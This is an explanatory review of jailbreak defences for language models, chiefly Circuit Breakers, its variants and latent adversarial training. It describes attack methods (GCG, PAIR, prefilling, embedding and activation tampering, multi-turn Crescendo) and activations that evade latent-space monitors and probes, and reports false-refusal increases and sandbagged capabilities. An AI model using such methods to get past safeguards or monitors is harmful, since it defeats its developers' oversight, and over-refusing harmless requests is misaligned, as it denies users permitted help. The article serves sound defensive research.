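# Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training as jailbreak defences, and whether they remove or hide harmful activations

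## Jailbreaks, activations and why defences moved inside the model

Circuit Breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) are methods for making large language models harder to jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as working malware or help with a weapon. Both methods act on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) redirected the activations behind harmful replies. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models while an adversary disturbed their activations. Most earlier training-based defences had worked on the text of the reply, and attackers kept finding ways around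 them.

### Refusal training and how shallow it is

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of documents, and the model can learn harmful knowledge from them. They then fine-tune the model, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, to make it an assistant. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model refusals to imitate, or let it write its own replies and reward the acceptable ones. In both cases, the training signal comes from the reply and doesn't specify what should happen to the harmful knowledge.

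*Jailbroken* (2023) traced the failures of this training to two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can word a request so that the two goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from far more varied text than it learns its refusals from, so it can understand inputs its safety training never covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) supports this explanation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

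In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. The base model, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions. When the researchers forced its replies to open with a short refusal phrase, the harmful share fell to 2.1% with the most effective phrase. This took no further training, because text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

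Refusal training seems to exploit this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of trained and untrained models along harmful answers and found that they differed mostly in the first few tokens. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%. This happens because people who write training examples don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer, and a model that always opens with an apology almost never reaches that point during reward training, so it gets almost no penalty for what it would do there. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

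### Activations, directions and probes

A model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. In the models that most of this research uses, the list has a few thousand entries and the stack a few dozen layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in this form:

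h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the vector after attention adds its output. This running total is called the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer for one token, and the last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token. Every harmful reply therefore depends on these vectors. Attack prompts can take endless forms, but the activations that lead to harmful answers may have much in common. Zou and colleagues based Circuit Breakers on that possibility.

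When researchers look for a concept in a model's activations, they usually look for a direction. Suppose each activation in a toy model has only three numbers. At some layer, the average activation is (5, 4, 1) over many harmful requests and (2, 0, 1) over harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4, 0), the direction in which the two groups differ. Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

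An activation's score along this direction is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the direction. The harmful average scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 and the harmless average scores 1.2. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property such as harmfulness from activations, and the simplest probe here would flag everything above 3.7, the midpoint between the two averages. It would flag a new activation (4, 3, 1), which scores 4.8. The activation (2, 0, 9) scores 1.2, the same as the harmless average, because the probe gives the last entry no weight, even though that entry is unlike anything in either group. The probe would therefore miss this activation even if later layers could turn it into a harmful answer.

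Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to −1 (opposite directions). For example, (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4, 0) and (4, −3, 0) have a similarity of 0, although both have length 5. A cosine of 0 therefore shows that two vectors are orthogonal, but not how large they are or what the rest of the model can do with them.

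Real models contain directions like the one in the toy example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtracted averages in the same way in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the resulting direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, including a question about the benefits of yoga.

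The single direction was a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, yet pushing a model along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a direction controlling refusal need not be the only place where the model represents it.

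Probes began as a diagnostic tool, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how developers have since turned them into safety monitors. A successful probe shows that the information can be decoded from the activations, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention like the one Arditi and colleagues made. Nor does a failed probe show that the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a different form from the one the probe tests for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 99% when researchers had it distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones. Other concepts don't lie along a straight line at all. Some models, for example,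 arrange the days of the week in a circle.

### What the attacker controls

Whether a defence holds depends heavily on what the attacker can control. An attacker with only chat access can write messages and read replies, perhaps using a second language model to draft and refine the messages. A stronger attacker can also write the start of the reply, which the model then continues. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can do this, and in 2024 some commercial services allowed it too. The shallowness that Qi and colleagues measured makes control over the start of the reply a serious threat.

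An attacker with more access can directly set the input embeddings, the vectors that tokens are converted to before the first layer. Typed text can produce only one fixed vector per vocabulary token, but this attacker can choose values that no text would produce. Zou and colleagues call this an unrealistically strong threat and test it as a proxy for the worst case. Attackers with the most access change activations in the middle of the computation, for instance by subtracting a refusal direction, or alter the weights by fine-tuning.

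Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a well-known attack, searches for a string of text that makes the model more likely to comply. The search needs access to the model's weights, but the result is ordinary text that can sometimes work on other models.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, give two reasons for testing a model against attacks that a chat user can't carry out, such as changing its activations or weights. The first is that people who download an open-weight model can carry them out. The second is that a search over prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, since nobody can try them all. Testing against stronger attacks therefore adds a safety margin, as structural engineers do when they design buildings for several times the expected load. In the paper's experiments, the success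 of some attacks on activations and weights correlated with the success of prompt attacks held out from training.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. For each model, they found a tampering attack that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth.

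### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. They used to compute it in incompatible ways. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different set-ups in earlier work, and showed that changing only the number of tokens the model generates could change some reported rates by up to 30%.

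HarmBench, their replacement, is a fixed set of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, across areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and misinformation. An attack produces N test inputs for a behaviour, the target model answers each one, and a classifier marks each answer 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not:

ASR = (number of answers marked 1) / N

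An attack counts as successful if the model clearly attempted the task, even if, for example, the malware it wrote would not run. This is because the benchmark is meant to measure safeguards separately from the model's competence.

The rate is therefore only as accurate as the classifier. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different automatic grader, StrongREJECT, and estimated from their own reading that in some cases most of the successes it reported might be false positives. An ASR also covers only the attacks that were tried. As Hossain and colleagues point out, HarmBench's attacks all work through the input, so a low ASR on HarmBench doesn't show whether a model resists tampering.

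### Adversarial training and R2D2

Adversarial training means finding inputs that make a model fail, training the model to respond correctly to them, and repeating the process as the attacks adapt. The method came from image recognition and is awkward to use with language models because attacks on text are slow to compute. A single GCG attack on a 7-billion-parameter model took Mazeika and colleagues about 20 minutes.

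HarmBench introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which keeps a pool of 180 attack inputs and improves a few of them against the current model at every training step, instead of computing each attack from scratch. One part of the training loss lowers the probability of the harmful reply that the attack is designed to produce, another raises the probability of a fixed refusal, and a third preserves ordinary conversational ability. GCG's attack success rate was 5.9% on the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time.

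The gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG, as Mazeika and colleagues themselves reported. Zou and colleagues later ran R2D2 through a wider range of attacks, with these success rates (in per cent):

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, refusal-trained | Mistral-7B, refusal-trained | Mistral-7B, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 57.8 | 16.5 |
| PAIR (a second model writes the prompts) | 18.7 | 69.5 | 59.9 |
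| GCG | 44.5 | 88.7 | 7.8 |
| Control of the start of the reply | 84.9 | 95.0 | 46.9 |
| Control of input embeddings | 80.4 | 92.1 | 46.3 |
| Control of activations | 91.2 | 73.7 | 30.7 |

R2D2 almost entirely blocked the attack it was trained against, but PAIR, which needs only chat access, still succeeded on 60% of requests. The two Mistral models also had different fine-tuning, so the gap between their columns is only a rough guide to the effect of adversarial training. The variation between attacks within the R2D2 column doesn't depend on that comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that R2D2 took more than 6,500 times as much computation as plain refusal training in their own experiments. Training against more kinds of attack would take even more computation and still leave out any that attackers invent later.

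### Suppressed, removed or hidden

Both newer defences rest on the hypothesis that these weaknesses keep appearing because fine-tuning suppresses abilities without removing them. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in models small enough to analyse in detail. In one experiment, they wrote the ability to count a certain token directly into a model's weights, then fine-tuned the model to count a different token. The two counts could differ by a constant in the fine-tuning data, so the model could get the new count by adding a fixed correction to the old one.

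In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the old ability typically survived beneath a thin layer of adjustment, which they call a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or neurons could restore the old behaviour, and retraining on the original kind of data did so within a few steps. A simple probe could still read the old answer from the activations.

Jain and colleagues studied mostly toy models, with some supporting tests on a language model trained on children's stories, and they fine-tuned with small updates. Their result makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that refusal training adds a wrapper in large models too, and it doesn't show what harsher methods do. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the wrapper directly and hypothesise that training against disturbed activations will better remove the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that refusal training leaves harmful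 internal states accessible to anyone who gets past the refusal, and they present Circuit Breakers as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output.

Removing a harmful ability is the strongest of three outcomes a defence can have. If the ability is removed, no prompt or change to the activations brings it out, and retraining the model to regain it takes about as much work as teaching a model that never had it. If the ability is blocked, the machinery for it survives, but the defence stops it from running to completion. If the ability is hidden from the defence, the model can still produce the harmful answer through activations that the defence does not recognise. One model can show different outcomes for different abilities, and an ability that is blocked against one attack may still be reachable by another that uses activations the defence misses.

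A low attack success rate is compatible with removal, blocking and hiding. Retraining helps to distinguish removal from the other two, because an ability that returns after a few training steps was probably never removed. Distinguishing blocking from hiding requires examining the activations during a successful attack. Even then, a probe may find nothing because it was based on the wrong description of what the model represents, as in the Othello case.

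*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) calls the hidden case an "obfuscated activation", meaning one that leads to harmful output but looks harmless to a defence that reads or targets activations, much as (2, 0, 9) did to the toy probe. How hard it is for an attacker to meet both conditions depends on how many different regions of activation space lead to the same harmful behaviour. A defence could learn to cover a single region, but if there are many, training against a sample of harmful activations may leave the others usable, whether the defence is built into the weights or is a separate monitor.

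## How Circuit Breakers redirect harmful representations

A model writes a harmful answer one token at a time, and every token depends on suitable activations. Zou and colleagues reasoned that an attacker has to sustain this process for the whole answer, so a defender can interrupt it at any point. They also expected harmful answers to be easier to cover than attacks, since developers can collect examples of answers they never want.

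The defence trains a model on examples of harmful text until its activations on such text no longer resemble the original ones. When attacked, the trained model often starts the harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text. Zou and colleagues call this family of methods "circuit breaking", and the one they tested is representation rerouting (RR).

### Harmful answers without their requests

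Training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains text that should trigger the rerouting. To build it, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and answers in many categories. They discarded any that closely resembled HarmBench's behaviours because they planned to test on that benchmark. The retain set contains text the model should process as before. It combines ordinary conversations with XSTest, a collection of prompts for measuring exaggerated refusals.

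Models that already refuse well, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, need different training data. When such a model processes a harmful request, its activations probably already reflect the coming refusal. Adding a harmful answer after the request therefore doesn't reproduce a successful jailbreak well, and rerouting the resulting activations could damage the refusal itself. To address this, Zou and colleagues added harmful answers with the requests removed. Without a request to refuse, the model is closer to its state after an attacker has bypassed the refusal. They also added refusals to the retain set. They intended the model to refuse as it did before, with rerouting as a backup when refusal fails.

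On Llama-3, including answers without requests lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set lowered it further, to 0.6%, but also reduced the model's general ability. Zou and colleagues added neither the answers without requests nor the refusals for Mistral-7B, which had little refusal behaviour to protect.

### The loss, worked by hand

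Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and supplies the original activations. The other is trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner, trainable matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but a rank-16 addition to it has only 131,072 numbers to train. Zou and colleagues found LoRA more stable than changing the weights directly, and better at preserving the model's other behaviour.

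At each step, both copies process a batch from each set. "Old" below means the frozen copy's activation, and "new" means the trained copy's activation at the same token and layer:

Rerouting loss (harmful text) = ReLU(cosine similarity of old and new)

Retain loss (other text) = length of (new − old)

Total loss = c₁ × rerouting loss + c₂ × retain loss

The loss is the ReLU of the cosine similarity between the old and new activations, so a positive similarity is unchanged and a negative one becomes 0. Suppose the old activation for a harmful token is (3, 4). Before training, the new activation is the same, so the cosine similarity and the loss are both 1. If training moves the new activation to (4, 3), the loss is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which is barely lower. If training moves it to (4, −3), the loss is (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.

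At (−3, −4), the exact opposite of the old activation, the cosine similarity is −1, but ReLU turns it into 0. Pushing an activation beyond a right angle therefore doesn't reduce the loss any further. The activation's length doesn't affect the loss either, so (40, −30) also has a loss of 0.

The retain loss penalises any change in a harmless token's activation. If the activation moves from (3, 4) to (3, 5), the loss is 1. If it moves from (3, 4) to (4, −3) instead, the retain loss is √(1 + 49), or about 7.1, whereas the rerouting loss would be 0.

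The weights c₁ and c₂ change during training. At step t out of T:

c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = αt/2T

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The table shows the weights and the total loss for a harmful activation at (4, 3) and a harmless one that has moved by a distance of 1, if neither moved again:

| Step | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retaining | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
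| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9.6 + 0 = 9.6 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 + 2.5 = 9.7 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 + 5 = 9.8 |

Early training is almost entirely about breaking the harmful activations. By the end, damage to harmless ones matters just as much.

Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to the 20th. Each training step used a batch of 16 examples, and training took 20 minutes on a single GPU. The trained model needs no more compute to run than the original.

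A loss of 0 means only that the new activation is at right angles to the old one. If the activation is a list of 4,096 numbers, that leaves 4,095 independent directions, and the loss is the same for all of them. A later layer that responded only to the old direction would now get no signal from the new activation, but the model may still have the ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested models with deliberately locked abilities and found that rerouting blocked an ability without erasing it.

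### How the loss differs from RMU's

Circuit Breakers developed out of representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method from earlier in 2024. Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities, and RMU's original targets included hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss in this form, averaged over examples:

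Loss = ‖new − c·u‖² (text to forget) + α‖new − old‖² (text to retain)

Here u is a random unit vector that the developers draw once and keep fixed, and c is a constant that sets the target vector's length. RMU therefore moves the activations for all hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, whereas rerouting moves each harmful activation away from its original value without specifying where it should end up.

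The two losses can rank the same activations in opposite orders. If u is (0.8, 0.6) and c is 10, the target is (8, 6). The squared distance to the target is 16 + 9 = 25 from an activation at (4, 3) and 16 + 81 = 97 from one at (4, −3), so the loss based on distance is lower for (4, 3). But if the old activation was (3, 4), the rerouting loss is 0.96 for (4, 3) and 0 for (4, −3).

RMU can fail in deeper layers because its target has a fixed length, c. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and Dang and colleagues found that RMU's forgetting loss does not converge where they are already longer than c. With c at 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, but was ineffective from layer 11 onwards. Their Adaptive RMU instead sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activation's length. Applied at layer 7, RMU cut accuracy on hazardous-biology questions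 from 63.7% to 28.8%. Adaptive RMU cut it to 23.7% but reduced general knowledge slightly more.

Zou and colleagues had the same difficulty with RMU's loss on Llama-3, where training didn't converge. Training did converge when they pulled activations towards a new random vector at every step, but attacks still succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, against 2.5% for rerouting. Rerouting works at layers 10 and 20 without this kind of tuning, probably because cosine similarity ignores length.

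The ranking was different on Mistral, where RMU's loss lowered the average attack success rate to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for rerouting. But the RMU model scored 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, while the rerouted model scored 7.5. Compared with using random targets, rerouting trains more stably and preserves more of the model's ability, but it isn't always more robust.

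Dang and colleagues also suggest why RMU resists GCG, which uses the model's own gradients to guide its search. If every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same vector, small changes to the prompt barely alter the model's output, so the search has almost no signal to follow. A defence can therefore defeat a gradient search by making it harder to run, even if another kind of attack could still bring out the harmful answer. This explanation may apply less strongly to Circuit Breakers, because rerouted activations don't all go to one point.

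### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested each model with ten kinds of input from HarmBench and elsewhere, including plain requests. Rerouting cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. The table gives the remaining rates in per cent, and its last column covers Cygnet, a separate model also based on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B with RR | Cygnet |
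|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4.9 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 23.3 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 11.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Control of the start of the reply | 4.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Control of input embeddings | 15.7 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Control of activations | 6.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Average over all ten | 9.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

On Llama-3, Circuit Breakers reduced the success rate of attacks that control the start of the reply from 84.9% to 3.3%, one of the largest improvements. Refusal training is weak against these attacks because it mostly shapes the first few tokens, whereas the rerouting loss applies along the whole harmful answer. On Mistral, the most successful remaining attack was PAIR, which needs only chat access. R2D2 still did better than Circuit Breakers against GCG and requests translated into other languages.

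Zou and colleagues describe the attacks as unseen because the training included no attack prompts. However, they chose the training settings by testing candidates against ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, and later attacks succeeded far more often.

Circuit Breakers hardly changed scores on standard tests. Llama-3's MT-Bench score went from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning went from 68.8 to 68.3. False refusals rose more. Llama-3 refused 2.2% of 500 harmless requests from real users before training and 6.2% after. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* reported a much larger rise, from 4% to 38.5%, on a set of harmless prompts called OR-Bench.

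Cygnet is a product of Gray Swan AI, the security company where several of the paper's authors worked. Zou and colleagues describe it as combining circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. It scored higher than the original Llama-3 on both measures of ability, and the only successful attack was one that controlled its input embeddings. Average harmful output fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48, though Zou and colleagues describe the reduction as about two orders of magnitude.

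Cygnet combines several methods, so readers can't tell from its results how much rerouting contributed. Gray Swan AI presented it as an example of a model tuned for maximal safety and says it hardens Cygnet as it discovers new attacks, so outside testers are also evaluating a product that keeps changing. The Llama-3 model with rerouting alone is easier to study because Gray Swan AI has released its weights as *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*.

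Zou and colleagues also applied the method to a model that accepts images. By altering an image's pixels, an attacker can steer such a model much as they could by controlling its input embeddings. On 133 harmful pairs of text and image, altering the images raised the original model's compliance from 77.4% to 91.0%. Adding a written safety instruction cut compliance to 12.0% on unaltered images, but it rose to 96.2% on altered ones. With rerouting, compliance was 2.3% on unaltered images and 14.3% on altered ones.

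To test agents, which act by calling software functions, the researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. Llama-3 complied with 58% of them, or 82% when the researchers forced it to begin its reply with a function call. Rerouting reduced these figures to 8% and 14%, and the model's score on an ordinary function-calling test rose slightly.

### Coverage depends on the training examples

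Zou and colleagues tested whether harmful answers of every kind share the same activations, in which case any sample of them would be enough for training. They divided the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm and trained a separate Llama-3 model on each. Every model resisted requests from its own category well. Protection against the other categories depended on how close they were to the training data, and training on a broad category, such as harmful and illegal activities, gave wider protection than training on cybercrime. On Mistral, the choice of category mattered less.

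Some protection therefore carries over between categories of harm, but developers can't assume that it covers one they left out of training. The claim that the method works regardless of the attack holds only to the extent that the attack produces activations like those in the training set.

### Rerouting compared with a probe

If harmful activations are recognisable enough to reroute, a developer could monitor them instead. Zou and colleagues used the same data to train two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to distinguish the two sets using a single layer's activations. They stopped the model with a refusal as soon as a probe flagged any token of its answer as harmful. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused about as many harmless requests as the rerouted model did.

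| Average attack success rate over five settings (%) | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.6 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Small neural-network probe | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Rerouting | 11.2 | 3.1 |

The neural-network probe performed nearly as well as rerouting, and on Mistral it did better against two of the attacks. Much of Circuit Breakers' benefit may therefore come from checking activations throughout the answer, which either method can do. But the comparison favours the probes. The attackers didn't know about them and so didn't try to evade them, whereas the GCG and embedding attacks on the rerouted models used those models' own gradients.

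### What happens to the activations

To observe the rerouting, Zou and colleagues forced Llama-3 to begin its reply with the opening words of a harmful answer, then compared the activations of the original and trained models token by token. At layer 5 the activations stayed similar, as expected, because the loss applies only at layers 10 and 20. From layer 10 onwards, their cosine similarity dropped sharply while the model was processing the forced opening and had not yet generated any tokens.

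The rerouting began later in one of the Mistral examples, where the researchers had lightly disguised a key word. The cosine similarity fell only slightly, and the clearest change was a steep rise in the length of the later layers' activations after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues say this late triggering is common under attack. It is unclear how much a model can reveal before the rerouting takes hold.

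The activations often grew much longer in the other examples too, although the rerouting loss doesn't reward this. The growth may help to garble the output. Each later layer adds an update to the residual stream, but because transformers rescale a layer's input before processing it, the update doesn't grow with the vector it is added to. An update of length 1 can turn a vector of length 5 by about 11 degrees, but a vector of length 50 by only about 1 degree. Later layers could then do little to undo the rerouting.

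Because these changes are so large, Zou and colleagues suggest that a developer could detect them with a probe, stop the garbled text and show the user an explanation. Their evidence here is a handful of example prompts on two models. It shows that rerouting had its intended effect on text similar to its training data, but not what happens when a jailbreak succeeds.

### Variants for conversations and borderline requests

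Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should never produce. The method offers no protection when an attacker wants something that isn't harmful in itself, such as making an image classifier choose the wrong label.

The first limit soon became a practical problem with Crescendo, an attack that approaches its goal over several messages. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes it as highly effective against Circuit Breakers.

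In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added harmful multi-turn conversations to the circuit breaker set. On Llama-3-8B, the success rates of two multi-turn attacks fell, from 58.5% to 16.5% for ActorAttack and from 34% to 10% for Crescendo. The added conversations came from the same earlier work as ActorAttack, so the Crescendo result is better evidence that the protection carries over to other attacks. But the retrained model refused 36% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 8%.

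Lu and colleagues traced these refusals to requests that are harmless but mention something sensitive, such as a question about the health effects of a drug. Their activations lie close to harmful ones, and training that disturbs one group tends to disturb the other. X-Boundary keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third:

Separation loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of refusal activations and borderline-harmless activations)

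The extra loss involves refusals because this training leaves most harmful activations near those of refusals. Pushing refusals to a right angle from borderline cases therefore keeps harmful activations away from those cases too. False refusals on OR-Bench returned to 8%, while the ActorAttack rate stayed at 16.5%. False refusals on PHTest, another test of harmless prompts, fell from 52.0% to 28.7%, still about twice the original model's rate.

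### Variants that choose a destination

Other researchers changed what the rerouting loss leaves open, namely where harmful activations should go. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, replaced cosine similarity with distance. Their method, RepBend, has a loss with four terms:

Loss = ½‖new − old‖ (safe text) − α‖new − old‖ (unsafe text) − β × (similarity among new unsafe activations) + γ × (change in next-token probabilities on safe text)

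The third term pulls the activations for unsafe prompts towards one another, so that the model gives consistent refusals instead of varied nonsense. The second term has no natural stopping point. For an old activation of (3, 4), moving to (4, −3) gives a distance of about 7, and moving to (40, −30) gives about 50, so training can keep lowering the loss simply by lengthening the vectors. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out that RepBend therefore needs careful rules for when to stop.

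Simko and colleagues listed four properties that a defended model's activations should have. Harmless activations should stay near their old values, and harmful ones should move away from theirs. Harmful activations should also be close to one another and far from harmless ones. By their analysis, the Circuit Breakers loss promotes only the first two, and RepBend adds the clustering but not the separation. They proposed a loss that covers all four and showed that the other two are simplified special cases of it. For a harmful activation, the new loss is:

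ReLU(distance to the centre of the new harmful group − distance to its own old value + margin)

With a margin of 4, an activation at distance 2 from the centre and 7 from its old value has a loss of ReLU(2 − 7 + 4) = 0. If it were 3 from its old value, the loss would be 3. Unlike RepBend's second term, this term stops decreasing once the gap between the two distances reaches the margin. A matching term keeps harmless activations closer to their old values than to the harmful group.

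Simko and colleagues tested whether each defence moves activations equally far when the same harmful content appears in other formats and languages. For each of 159 behaviours, they divided the distance activations moved for each altered version by the distance they moved for the original, and kept the lowest ratio. An average of 1 would mean that even the least-moved versions moved as far as the originals. Circuit Breakers averaged 0.63 and the new loss averaged 0.80. Rerouting therefore moves activations less for some versions of the same content than for others, even when no attacker has searched for those versions.

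Researchers have since tried redirecting activations toward safety features. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studied models that later training had made less safe. The researchers pruned strongly active abilities, such as reasoning, to uncover the remaining safety features, then trained the model's activations to move closer to them.

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) also pushes activations away, but it trains a model so that its activations over a set of harmful prompts are arranged differently from those of another, frozen model. It targets attacks developed on one open model and then used on another. Within a family of models, such attacks succeeded more often between models with similar activations (a correlation of 0.91), but across families the correlation was weakly negative (−0.34), so similarity can't be the whole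 explanation for why attacks transfer.

The defence worked well against the attacks it targeted, cutting the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral from 36% to 1.1%. Attacks that directly controlled the input embeddings still succeeded on 40–88% of requests to the two largest models. Wertheizer and colleagues also report that Circuit Breakers garbled 77% of Llama-3's answers to harmless prompts and 22.1% of Mistral's.

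### Variants that search for harmful states

Other variants change where the harmful examples come from. Circuit Breakers uses a fixed set, which can't include activations that only a later attack would produce. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) collect examples during training instead. They keep a pool of jailbreak prompts, find those that the current model fails to refuse, and create variations on them. They then trace the connections that carry the harmful answer and train them towards refusals and the activations of a safe reference.

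On a mixed collection of jailbreaks, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B was 21.2% without a defence, 11.2% with Circuit Breakers and 4.4% with JPU. The defences helped Llama-3-8B much less, with corresponding rates of 16.4%, 14.8% and 12.2%. JPU also trains on jailbreak prompts, so it loses part of the appeal of Circuit Breakers, which is claimed to need no examples of attacks.

Simko and colleagues searched among activations instead of prompts. They inserted a small neural network between two layers and trained it to alter the activations so that the model would write harmful answers. The altered activations then served as the harmful examples, and the researchers retrained the network from time to time as the defence improved. They tested the result against an attacker who controls input embeddings, using 41 harmful behaviours and counting the best of six attempts on each:

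| Llama-3-8B model | Successes by HarmBench's classifier (of 41) | Successes by StrongREJECT (of 41) | School maths score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 37 | 75.4 |
| Circuit Breakers | 37 | 12 | 75.4 |
| RepBend | 30 | 16 | 49.1 |
| New loss | 27 | 5 | 74.3 |
| New loss with searched activations | 31 | 2 | 74.9 |

Circuit Breakers barely helped against this attack when HarmBench's classifier graded the answers, but cut successful attacks by about two-thirds when StrongREJECT graded them. The results differ this much because HarmBench's classifier often counts an answer as harmful based on its opening, even when the rest is gibberish.

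The new loss improved on Circuit Breakers by both measures. The benefit of searching for harmful activations is less certain, since the search led to three fewer successful jailbreaks by one grader's count and four more by the other's. Training with the search was also much slower, taking up to 12 hours on a single GPU.

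## How latent adversarial training hardens a model's activations

Circuit Breakers trains a model to produce different activations on harmful text. Latent adversarial training instead trains the model to give the right answer even when its activations are disturbed, without specifying what those activations should look like.

### The search and the training step

Each round of LAT has two steps. With the weights fixed, an inner search looks for a small change to the activations that makes the model fail. An outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, combine the two steps in a single objective, which in simplified notation is:

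Choose the weights that minimise the sum, over all examples, of max Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the prompt and y is the desired reply. The function f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, so f(x) gives the activations at that layer, and g is the rest of the model. The "max" is the inner search, which adds a perturbation δ of length at most ε to those activations.

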